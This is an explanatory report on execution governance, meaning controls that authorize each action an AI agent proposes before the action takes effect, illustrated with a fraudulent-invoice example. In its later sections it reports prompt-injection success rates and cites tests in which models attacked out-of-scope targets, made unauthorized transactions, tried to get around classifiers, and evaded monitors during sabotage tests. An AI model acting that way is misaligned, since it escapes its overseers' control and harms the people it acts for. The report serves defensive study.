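# Execution governance: authorizing AI agents' actions before they take effect in regulated environments

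## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering?

Execution governance is a recent name for controls that sit outside an AI model and authorize or refuse each action an AI agent proposes, before the action takes effect. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps through software tools. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard among the financial institutions that already deploy systems of several agents, for wealth management and for purchases initiated by agents.

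A chatbot's answer goes to a person, who can check it or ignore it, but an agent's output goes to another program, which may move money or change a record before anyone reads it. Execution governance concerns what happens between the agent's output and the program's response to it.

### How text becomes an action

A large language model, the kind of model behind most current agents, can only produce text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how developers work around this limit by listing tools in the model's prompt, with a note on when each tool applies and how to call it. A tool may be a web search, a database query or a payment service. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a prescribed format that names the tool and fills in its parameters. The surrounding software reads and executes the call.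 That software, not the model, holds the credentials (the passwords or keys that the outside service accepts).

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines it as the software that assembles the model's input text, sends it to the model, and executes the tool calls that come back, subject to the permissions the user has granted. The harness then adds each result to the text for the next round so that the model can respond to it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, likewise describes the model as proposing the next step and the harness as determining what the model sees and what it can do.

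Suppose an office manager asks an agent to restock printer paper. The model writes a call to the stock database, and the harness runs the query and returns a count of two boxes. The model then writes a second call to get the supplier's price list and a third to order twenty boxes. All three calls are text in the same format, but only the order is an action, here meaning a step that changes something outside the model, such as a payment, a record change or a command to a device.

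Weber calls this cycle a reason-and-act loop, and it runs until the model judges the task complete. Nobody fixes the number or order of the calls in advance. A company deploying such an agent can list the tools it has connected but not every action the agent will propose with them, so a review before deployment can't cover each action individually.

Weber notes that some authors use "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps. The narrower definition is more useful for controlling actions, because a component without tools changes nothing until a person or another program acts on its output.

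### Advice, proposals and effects

The same sentence from a model is advice when a person reads it and decides what to do, and a proposed action when it takes the form of a tool call that a harness could execute. The action takes effect only once the harness has executed the call and something outside has changed, such as when the supplier has the order or the bank has sent the money.

Builders of agent software increasingly separate proposing an action from executing it. In *Agentao*, Jin (2026) presents a harness in which the model proposes actions and the host system authorizes their execution, but he claims no formal safety guarantee for it. This separation lets the system block a prohibited action before execution. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, does not count an action blocked this way as a security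 violation. The model may still propose something foolish, or something an attacker planted in a web page, but a prohibited action does no damage if the system blocks it before execution.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to review a proposed operation in its final form, which is that it may differ materially from the user's original request. Wu and colleagues work for a security vendor, Havenlon, and have an interest in the point, but it is easy to verify. Software turns the request into a goal, the goal into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the calls into an operation with an exact amount and recipient. Circumstances can also change along the way, so an approval of the plan may no longer fit the operation. Wu and colleagues therefore place what they call the execution boundary at the last point where a control can still deny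 the action before it has an outside effect.

Checking an action before it takes effect matters more when the effect is hard to undo. Fatmi, whose firm develops a control of this kind, argues in *Faramesh* (2026) that people can ignore, revise or discard information, whereas execution commits a change. This is broadly right but somewhat too strong as a general rule, because some changes are easy to reverse. A company can correct a mistaken entry in its own address book in a minute, but it can't recall a confidential file from a stranger who has read it. When an error is easy to reverse, the company can let the agent act, inspect the results later and repair what went wrong. When it isn't, only a check before the effect can prevent the loss, though a later inspection can still assign blame and perhaps prevent a repetition.

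The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the scope of the agent's actions and its level of autonomy. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

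### Four levels of authority

Han distinguishes four levels of authority that an institution can delegate: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In a bank's lending department, an agent that assists retrieves the applicant's credit data, and a loan officer does the rest. An agent that recommends also suggests terms, which the officer may accept or reject. An agent that acts with approval issues the loan terms itself once a person has approved them. An agent that acts autonomously approves, denies or prices the loan, and no employee reviews the decision before the applicant receives it.

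The underlying model can be identical at all four levels. The levels differ in the tools and permissions around the model and in the point at which a person steps in. IMDA calls these action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions make possible; an agent that can only read a database has a smaller one than an agent that can also write to it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal. A company can restrict either. Restricting action-space is harder with computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard and can therefore do nearly anything a person could do at the same desk.

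The same agent can also operate at more than one level. IMDA describes an agent that works by itself and needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. Choosing that threshold is a business decision, and whoever makes it assumes that the amount is a good guide to the risk.

There is little evidence on how much authority people grant AI agents, and most of it comes from the firms that sell the models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models and reported that Claude Code, its programming agent, was working autonomously for longer. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work, so their habits are a poor guide to what a bank should allow.

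### The vocabulary of authorization

Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists had to let programs act without trusting them. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defenses kept outsiders off the machine but did little to stop an authorized user from writing a program to get at other people's files. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel of specialists proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user may do.

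Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

He then assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against them. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check whenever its supervisor program ran on a user's behalf. The supervisor did not qualify as the mechanism either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

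Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder collected the field's terms and design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the permissions and is therefore the unit of accountability in the system. Anderson's reference monitor handles only authorization and assumes that something else has already established the requester's identity correctly.

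Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles recur throughout the writing on AI agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. Under this principle, designers should also be wary of reusing an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user complains and someone fixes it, whereas a failure to forbid something harmful may go unnoticed for years.

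Later systems split the check between a decision point, which compares a request with the policy (the explicit rules that apply to it), and an enforcement point, which allows or blocks the action. At a cash machine, for example, the card and PIN authenticate the customer. The bank's computer is the decision point. It compares the requested sum with the balance and the daily limit, then authorizes or declines the withdrawal. The mechanism that releases the notes is the enforcement point. Mediation is complete if there is no other way to get notes out of the machine, even with the engineer's key at the back. The machine is fail-closed if it pays out nothing when the line to the bank is down.

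Most writers on AI agents prefer the term "fail-closed" for the last property, meaning that the control refuses an action when authorization is missing, invalid or impossible to evaluate. This also blocks some legitimate work. A bank may refuse cash to a customer who has money in the account because it prefers that inconvenience to the risk of paying a thief.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the whole scheme to agents. It asks developers to treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, as an untrusted component whose every request passes through a reference monitor. The monitor refuses a prohibited action whether an attacker manipulated the model, the model made an error, or its training left it with the wrong objectives. The paper also concedes that even well-engineered enforcement does not show that a policy expresses what people actually wanted.

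Anderson's panel pictured permissions as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. An entry that lets a program write to a payments file covers both a €10 payment and a €10 million payment. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) contrasts this kind of control with its own design for financial agents. A conventional reference monitor often decides whether a subject, such as a program, may access an object, such as a file, whereas the paper's design decides whether a specific machine-generated action may receive a temporary authorization. A pre-action authorization is a decision of this second kind, made about a specific action before it takes effect.

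### What makes an environment regulated

An agent that orders printer paper and one that refuses a mortgage work by the same mechanism, but the law attaches duties to the refusal. A lender that declines a loan must explain why, as Han points out, and supervisory guidance on financial models requires it to be able to show how it reached the decision. In execution governance, an environment is regulated when legal duties attach to particular actions and a person or organization must answer for them.

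A lender may have to explain an agent's decision long after it was made. Han gives the example of a federal examiner who asks why an applicant was refused six months after the refusal, when the model's supplier may have already updated it. In his experiment with credit data, a routine update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold between refusal and approval. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal. Because running the agent again may produce a different answer, the lender needs a record made at the time of the decision.

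A company needs a person who is accountable for an agent's recorded actions. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for any entity with permissions, and a company can set up an agent as one, with its own account and log entries. This lets the company trace what the agent did, but it does not transfer responsibility to the software. IMDA states that humans must remain accountable.

Paying a supplier is a modest example of an action that someone has to be accountable for. A company might authorize its agent to pay supplier invoices of up to €50,000. The agent then receives an invoice for €48,000 and an email asking for payment to a new bank account.

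## What does "execution governance" mean, and who uses the term?

A €50,000 limit lets the €48,000 payment through no matter who owns the new account. To catch a problem with the recipient, a control has to check this particular payment before the money leaves the company's bank. Vendors and researchers proposed many such controls for AI agents in 2026, nearly all under different names. "Execution governance" is one of those names, and its meaning comes mostly from companies that sell these controls.

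### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase goes back at least to 25 January 2026, when Airia published *From Guardrails to Governance* (2026). Airia sells software for managing AI in businesses, and the article ends by explaining how its product "enables execution governance" and inviting readers to schedule a demonstration. Airia argues that guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, evaluate language and were never designed to control tool calls. It therefore wants a layer that intercepts each call and checks whether the agent may use the system, whether it may perform the operation, whether the parameters are within limits, and whether current circumstances allow it.

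On 17 March the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published nearly the same text under Rahul Parwani's name. *From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026) leaves out Airia and the sales pitch, and the byline gives his job title, Head of Product, AI Security, but not his employer. He adds something close to a definition, writing that execution governance introduces central enforcement of policy across agents, explicit constraints on their behavior, a view of their tool use as it happens, and actions that an auditor can trace. Most of the article had appeared on a vendor's site seven weeks earlier, but someone who met the phrase on the association's site could easily take it for neutral terminology.

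Earlier uses may well exist, since both words are common in software and management. Neither text claims to have coined the phrase.

### 11/11 AI's definition

The most detailed definition comes from 11/11 AI, a company in Wyoming. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, invited comments on a report about AI in finance. The company sent it a white paper in July, 11/11 AI's *Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure* (2026), which defines execution governance as a control layer outside the AI system with three functions:

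- It judges every proposed action against explicit policy before the action runs.
- It enforces the decision, so that no action can run without approval in the area the layer covers.
- It produces cryptographic evidence of every decision, including refusals.

Each request to this layer includes a subject, an action, a resource and a context. For the supplier's invoice, the subject is the company's agent, the action is a payment instruction, the resource is the payment network and account, and the context includes the amount and the recipient. The layer can approve the request, deny it, hold it for a person to review, or "fail closed" if it can't evaluate the request, for example because the agent's identity token is invalid. Approval comes as a signed authorization, and the payment system must refuse to act without one. The company could write a policy that holds every payment to an unfamiliar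 account for review, whatever the amount.

The evidence is a chain of signed records. Each record has a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the record's contents. The chain links these hashes so that a later change to a record becomes visible. Anyone can check the signatures with the company's public keys.

A valid signature shows that 11/11 AI's key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent had no other way to act. 11/11 AI offers its published denials as the way to verify that an agent could not have acted without authorization, but a denial proves only that the control refused one request. An agent with a second set of bank credentials could pay the invoice without leaving a record in the chain.

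The company marks "Execution Governance" with the ™ symbol, which signals a trademark claim and does not require registration, and describes its technology as patent pending. The white paper states that it does not claim market adoption, regulatory endorsement or third-party certification. Direct connections to payment networks are still on the company's roadmap, and its developer kit is in private beta. The chapters on payments, settlement and custody therefore describe how the design would work at a bank and include no results from actual use at one.

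11/11 AI wrote every work in the reference list except three FSB reports and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company calls its specifications "RFCs," a name familiar from internet standards, and deposits them on Zenodo, an open repository that gives each upload a permanent, citable identifier without requiring review. In one of these papers, the company calls execution governance a "proposed infrastructure category," which is accurate. The FSB published the white paper as a response to its consultation, but that does not mean it endorsed the paper.

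### Other names for similar controls

Fatmi's "action authorization boundary" closely resembles 11/11 AI's layer, and he also describes his work as execution-time governance. He adds the requirement that two requests with the same meaning receive the same decision, however the agent phrases them. He deliberately does not address whether the agent understood its user, so the boundary would allow a payment that the policy permits even if nobody wanted it.

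The phrase "execution-time governance" also appears in a proposal on Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion site, though the proposal has no official standing. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance* argues that ordinary policy engines are weak because they return a decision and rely on the application to enforce it. It proposes a control that holds a signing key or other secret without which the output can't take effect. The design is based on HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, under which a browser won't proceed without a valid certificate. The proposal is broader than 11/11 AI's because it covers credit denials and clinical diagnoses as well as tool calls, and it requires a check that nobody has swapped the approved model for another.

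The same Futurium page includes objections about who would run the authority that holds the keys, who would pay for it, and what would happen if it failed. These are serious problems for a central authority that serves a whole industry. A company that holds its own keys has a smaller version of the last problem, because its agents stop working if its control fails. *Execution-Finality Protocol Layer* (Das, 2026) applies a similar idea beyond AI, to satellites, telecommunications and industrial machinery. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the engineers who maintain internet standards.

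Malka Sprung, the founder of a company called GOLDAi, approaches the matter from banking and asks where an institution's authority should reside. GOLDAi's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the same FSB consultation, includes Sprung's working paper of 18 July 2026 on a "determination layer." Sprung separates four things that people tend to run together:

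- An output is whatever the model produces.
- A recommendation is an interpretation that binds nobody.
- A determination is the institution's decision, under stated rules and on stated facts, about whether an action may proceed.
- An effect is the change itself.

A model may produce an output or a recommendation, but it must never make the determination. In the invoice case, the agent can recommend paying the new account, but the company's rules or an authorized employee must determine whether the agent pays it. Sprung accepts a human decision as a determination only if the person has proven their identity, holds the authority, sees the relevant evidence and leaves a record, so clicking "approve" by reflex does not count.

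Sprung credits the general principle to Alan L. McCann, who published two papers on it in April and May 2026. As Sprung describes them, McCann distinguishes governing what a model says from governing what a system does. He argues that a system should be designed so that its governance covers exactly what it has the power to do. This requirement is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation. In the second paper, McCann adds that a system can meet it without restricting what its programs may compute internally.

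Sprung contributes a list of what a bank would have to show about each decision: who had authority, which obligation applied, which facts the bank relied on and which version of the rules was in force. Sprung claims only that one system can meet all these requirements at once, and leaves open whether it would outperform the alternatives. A working implementation passes tests of the requirements. GOLDAi has not published the tests but offers them to reviewers on request. Sprung discloses a commercial interest in GOLDAi and a pending US patent application.

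The consultancy Deloitte, which advises the kinds of organizations that would install such a control, calls its version the Agent Action Enforcement Layer. In *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer*, the agent first submits its whole plan as a graph of steps and dependencies. The layer evaluates each step in the context of the others and issues a short-lived token for each one it approves, and a gateway blocks any action that doesn't match its token. The layer can therefore account for where a step leads, provided the agent follows its plan. An agent that changes course after an unexpected result has to submit a new plan.

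Two research proposals differ in what they ask of the agent. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) propose a control that can revise an agent's proposed action as well as approve, block or escalate it. They report that unsafe executions fell from 88% to 0% while valid successes rose from 12% to 96%. They attribute the gain to combining enforcement with structured recovery, because blocking alone did not produce it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) has the agent collect signed confirmations from independent services and take them to a hub, which either carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it. To pay the supplier, an agent with no payment authority of its own might need one service to confirm the purchase order and another to confirm the bank account.

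### Is it a new category?

11/11 AI argues for a new category because the way financial firms govern AI today does not examine individual actions. Firms validate and monitor their models, control the data behind them, and assign someone to own the risks. The company says all of this work examines a system over its lifecycle, from first proposal to retirement. A model can pass every validation and still attempt a transfer outside its mandate. 11/11 AI compares model governance to licensing a driver, and execution governance to enforcing traffic law on every journey.

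The distinction is sound, but the analogy weakens it because police mostly enforce traffic law after a driver has broken it. A barrier at a railroad crossing would be a better comparison, since it stops cars before they reach the tracks.

A larger weakness is that 11/11 AI compares execution governance only with other ways of governing AI. Banks had controls on individual transactions long before they had agents. Cash machines, for example, check every withdrawal. The company partly concedes this when it calls its design a generalization of two controls that the FSB's report already recommends: a second approval for large payments and limits on agents' access to payment systems. A gap in how firms govern AI, if there is one, doesn't mean that their payments were going unchecked.

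Other authors make the claim more strongly. *The Execution Gap* calls for a new category of infrastructure, and Meyman, in a paper on Zenodo, presents execution-time authorization as a basic building block of AI governance. Fatmi argues that his boundary cannot be derived from existing tools. He says that identity and access management, the software that controls which accounts may use which resources, determines who may act but not whether a specific action should run. He adds that logs come too late to stop an action and that guardrails constrain text rather than actions.

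Wu and colleagues, who also work for a security vendor, describe the existing tools differently, noting that some authorization systems can already evaluate requests down to the exact parameters of an operation. Their account is more credible than Fatmi's on this point because it makes their own work look less original. Fatmi also judges the alternatives against his own definition, which includes deterministic decisions and replayable records, so their failure to meet it is unsurprising.

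Wu and colleagues trace the parts of EBL-Core, the specification they propose, to older work on reference monitors, authorization languages, and capability systems, in which a program needs a protected token to use a resource. They also list seven earlier systems built for agents, including Progent, which checks every tool call and its arguments against a written policy.

Wu and colleagues present a contract that joins these parts as their new contribution. It specifies which facts must together justify an action, ties the permission to one exact action, and states when the permission lapses. They argue that without such a contract, two well-designed systems can disagree about which version of an action somebody approved, or when the approval stopped being valid. They compare EBL-Core with six earlier approaches and find that only EBL-Core specifies every property listed. But the listed properties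 are EBL-Core's own requirements, and Wu and colleagues say the comparison does not rank the alternatives.

Researchers working on narrower problems already assume that each action is checked before it runs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) names six systems as examples of existing controls that gate actions, revoke permissions or protect the execution boundary. It then addresses a different problem, that an early approval can't guarantee the safety of an action that runs later. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an insurance example, in which an agent may still have permission to issue policies after the facts of an application have changed and the decision to insure that applicant no longer holds. The paper finds that some older methods recheck permissions during use, but none of the older methods it surveys combines a business decision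 tied to the current facts with a fresh check at execution.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says the objective is not new, since organizations have always wanted automated systems to finish useful work while keeping the expected cost of rule-breaking acceptable. Sprung has a patent application to defend, but also accepts that the underlying technologies exist and claims only the specification of the layer.

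The best argument that execution governance is new is that agents differ from the users that existing controls were designed for. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that businesses built their access controls over three decades for people and conventional software services. People stay for years and services run for months, but an agent may exist only briefly, and it chooses its own actions and sets their parameters on the spot. A company may also discover agents on its systems that nobody registered. These differences make the old checks harder to apply and give companies a reason to add new ones, but they don't change what a check is. "Execution governance" is best understood as a new name for an established kind of control, applied to an unusual kind of requester.

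### Five questions for comparing rules

An established kind of control should have left traces in older law, and finding them requires a test that doesn't depend on anyone's product. 11/11 AI lists five engineering requirements. The control must be independent of the system it governs, act before the effect, fail closed, work uniformly at any volume, and produce records that outsiders can verify. Four of these carry over to legal rules with small changes. Uniformity at any volume does not, because it concerns how software performs under load. A better fifth test is whether the check covers the individual action, which all the main definitions require. The resulting questions are:

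1. **Does the check come before the effect?** A check that runs after the money has left can only help to recover it.
2. **Does it cover the individual action?** A general license to trade or to make payments does not count, because it says nothing about the trade or payment at hand.
3. **Is it independent of the proposer?** The agent must not be able to approve its own request or rewrite the rules that apply to it.
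4. **Does it refuse by default?** Without a valid authorization, the action should not run.
5. **Does it leave a record?** Someone else should be able to establish later what the control decided and why.

The definitions agree closely on the first three. They differ on how strict the refusal should be and what sort of record is enough.

| Source | If authorization is missing or uncertain | Record |
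|---|---|---|
| Airia | The action proceeds only after the checks pass | Actions that an auditor can trace |
| 11/11 AI | Always refuse | Signed and chained record of every decision |
| Fatmi | Deny or defer | Cryptographically bound record that permits replay |
| GOLDAi | Deny or refer consequential actions; relax the rule for low-risk tasks | Tamper-evident record that permits replay, by any suitable technology |
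| Deloitte | Block any action without a matching token | Tamper-evident record |

Sprung rejects a universal rule of refusal because it can delay legitimate payments, lock customers out and tempt staff to bypass the system. The disagreement with 11/11 AI is smaller than it appears, because Sprung's example of a task that may continue under uncertainty is an advisory answer that states its limitations, which changes nothing outside the model. For irreversible or legally significant actions, Sprung also wants the control to stop the automated process and either deny the request or refer it to a person. The objection still matters for the fourth question, because a rule that refuses by default may be stricter without being better for the people it affects.

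The fifth question is about a record rather than cryptographic proof because only some of the definitions require cryptography. Sprung calls a record "evidence, not proof," because the facts in it may be false and the rule may be wrong.

Most of the definitions require complete mediation, but it is not on the list. Wu and colleagues observe that it depends on how a company installs and protects the system. A regulation can require complete mediation, but its text doesn't show whether a particular bank has achieved it.

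Logging alone isn't execution governance, because a log can't stop an action. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on the identities that software uses, says the most common misuse of the idea is treating an audit log written afterward as authorization. 11/11 AI suggests that a bank start in an observation mode that only generates evidence, but by the company's own definition, a bank at that stage doesn't yet have execution governance.

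Model validation also falls outside execution governance, because it tests how a model tends to perform and doesn't approve particular actions. Reviewing actions afterward doesn't count either, even when a careful person does it promptly.

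## How does it differ from alignment, output filtering and access control?

A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers has other controls besides a check on each payment. The developer has trained the model to behave well, the company has given the agent written instructions, and the bank asks for credentials. Companies that sell execution governance argue that these controls are not enough. Fatmi argues that most of them could never be enough, because they act at the wrong point.

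Suppose the €48,000 invoice is genuine, but a thief sent the email asking for payment to a new account. The agent has permission to pay invoices of up to €50,000. Six kinds of control might stop the payment, and they act on different things at different times.

| Control | What it acts on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model's tendencies | Before deployment |
| System-prompt instructions | The text the model reads | During each task |
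| Output filter | The text the model writes | Before a person or program receives it |
| Access control | The agent's permissions | When the agent requests a tool or resource |
| Execution governance | One proposed action | Just before it takes effect |
| Monitoring | Records of what the agent did | Afterward |

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy examine most of these controls in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* and conclude that each is useful but incomplete. They treat human approval as a step that a control can require, rather than as a control in itself. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine for agents. The paper reports no experiments, so its case rests on reasoning, which mostly holds up. Developers' own test results now provide some of the missing numbers.

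### Training and instructions

Alignment training changes how likely different outputs are, but it doesn't make any output impossible. Unlike every other control, it can help in situations nobody wrote a rule for. A well-trained model might recognize an emailed change of bank details as a common sign of fraud and ask the office manager about it, even if no one had mentioned bank details.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this kind of unwritten restraint. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard security exercises and planted another target in the surrounding test system, outside the assigned task. At its highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test covers two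 planted services in one unusual kind of task.

In a second test, which is closer to the invoice case, OpenAI had its models use realistic office software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0%, and Astra's was 6.8%.

OpenAI then repeated the test with a confirmation policy, a written instruction telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The rate of unauthorized transactions fell to 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra. That was a drop of about four-fifths for the older model and a little over a third for the newer one, which started from a lower rate. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the percentages don't represent error rates in ordinary office use.

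The remaining 4.3% shows the limit of a written instruction. A system prompt, the standing text a company gives the model, changes what the model is likely to propose. If the model proposes the payment anyway, the prompt cannot stop the harness from executing it. Kaptein and colleagues describe prompting as changing the odds of each course of action an agent might take without ruling any out. If the office manager had written "never pay a new account without asking me," the agent would probably have asked.

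### How often do models obey a stranger's instructions?

The thief's email could try to take over the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads while doing its job. Or it could simply lie about the bank account.

Developers now publish figures on prompt injection. The most recent are in OpenAI's September card for Astra and Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat reported the results for earlier Claude models. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied most of the tests.

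| Model | Test | One attempt succeeds | At least one of several succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older test | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Anthropic |
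| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Not listed | 27.0% in 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Not listed | 8.5% in 15 | OpenAI |

Models have become harder to hijack, but the table can't be used to rank them because it combines results from two sets of attacks. Sol's result was 20.0% on one set and 27.0% on the other, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not comparable. The setting matters at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 did badly when it operated a graphical interface, but VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

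Added safeguards also help, but by very different amounts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reported that they cut the rate for Opus 4.8 in a web browser to 0.5%. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, they only cut the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Opus 5 did better still in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, but also cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic itself warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist those and still fall to a new one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful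 risk. On the other hand, Anthropic chose its 1,130 attacks because they worked well across several models, so an average malicious email would presumably succeed less often.

These figures have little bearing on an email that contains a false claim but no injected command. If the thief writes that the supplier has changed banks, an agent that pays the new account is still following its user's instruction to pay the supplier, but it has the wrong facts. A model could therefore resist every injected command and still send the €48,000 to the thief.

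### Filters on text

An output filter works well when the problem is visible in the text, such as an identity number in an outgoing email. The invoice tool call contains a supplier's name, an amount and an account number. None of these is offensive or secret, and the thief's account number looks like any other, so an ordinary filter would let the payment through.

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish external filters from guardrails that run inside the agent's process. They don't count internal guardrails as governance, because nobody can audit or update them independently of the agent, and an agent that can write and run code could in principle bypass them. This objection doesn't apply to external filters, which an agent can't rewrite as easily.

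Current products do not fit neatly into Parwani's distinction between guardrails, which evaluate language, and controls on actions. Anthropic uses probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Some of its products add a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls before they run. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain commands before they run outside a restricted area.

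Both features check an individual action before it takes effect, so they come close to execution governance. The main difference is that a trained model makes the judgment instead of an explicit policy. Kaptein and colleagues insist on deterministic policies, which always give the same decision for the same inputs, because an auditor can then reproduce the decision. A classifier's decisions are less certain, but its developers have to anticipate fewer cases. It might flag the payment as suspicious even if nobody had written a rule about new accounts, though there is no guarantee that it would.

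### Permissions

Access control is the oldest of these controls and the hardest to distinguish from execution governance. Kaptein and colleagues make the comparison with a formula. They write a policy as a function,

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent, P is the list of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is what the organization knows about its other agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list of permissions and 1 if it isn't, whatever the amount, the recipient or the earlier steps. A system prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it doesn't evaluate anything.

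Access control can guarantee that a whole category of action won't happen. If the company withdraws the agent's permission to make payments, the thief gets nothing, but an employee has to pay every invoice by hand. If the agent keeps its permission, ordinary access control allows the €48,000 payment.

The formula makes the difference look sharper than it is, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that access control ignores context only "in most implementations." The company's €50,000 limit already depends on the amount. A bank might also let a business restrict payments to a list of approved accounts, which would stop the thief. Such a list can count as access control or as a simple form of execution governance. The two differ mainly in how much of the proposed action and its circumstances they check.

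### A rule about new accounts

Execution governance stops the wrong payment if the policy includes a suitable rule, such as holding any payment to an account no employee has verified. The rule only has to identify an unverified account, which is much easier than detecting the fraud. An employee can then phone the supplier.

If the policy contains only the €50,000 limit, the check will authorize the theft and record the authorization. The check also needs a source of facts that the agent can't change. An agent with permission to edit supplier records might first enter the thief's account there, and the payment would then look routine. This problem comes from the sequence of actions rather than from a single action.

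Monitoring comes too late to stop this payment. Someone at the company finds the transfer in the log after the real supplier asks for its money. Kaptein and colleagues call this kind of control purely detective, but they note that it may be the only kind available to a company using an outside agent service, which may provide logs but no way to intercept an action.

Monitoring can still limit the damage when an agent keeps going. OpenAI's internal monitoring alerts people who can stop a running task. Monitoring can also uncover behavior that no one wrote a rule against. Anthropic found through monitoring that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. But OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's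 internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

### Small probabilities over many actions

The case for an external check is strongest when an agent acts very often. Assume, purely for illustration, that each action has a 0.1% chance of being forbidden and that an agent takes 10,000 actions, each independent of the others. The expected number of violations is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

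The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.999^10,000,

which is more than 99.99%. A model ten times better would still leave one expected violation and a 63% chance of at least one. Better training reduces the number of violations, but a company that can't tolerate even one would need an extraordinarily good model.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. If each attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 99% of the time, but the rate measured in tests was 63%. Evidently, nearly every attempt fails in some situations, while attacks succeed quickly in others.

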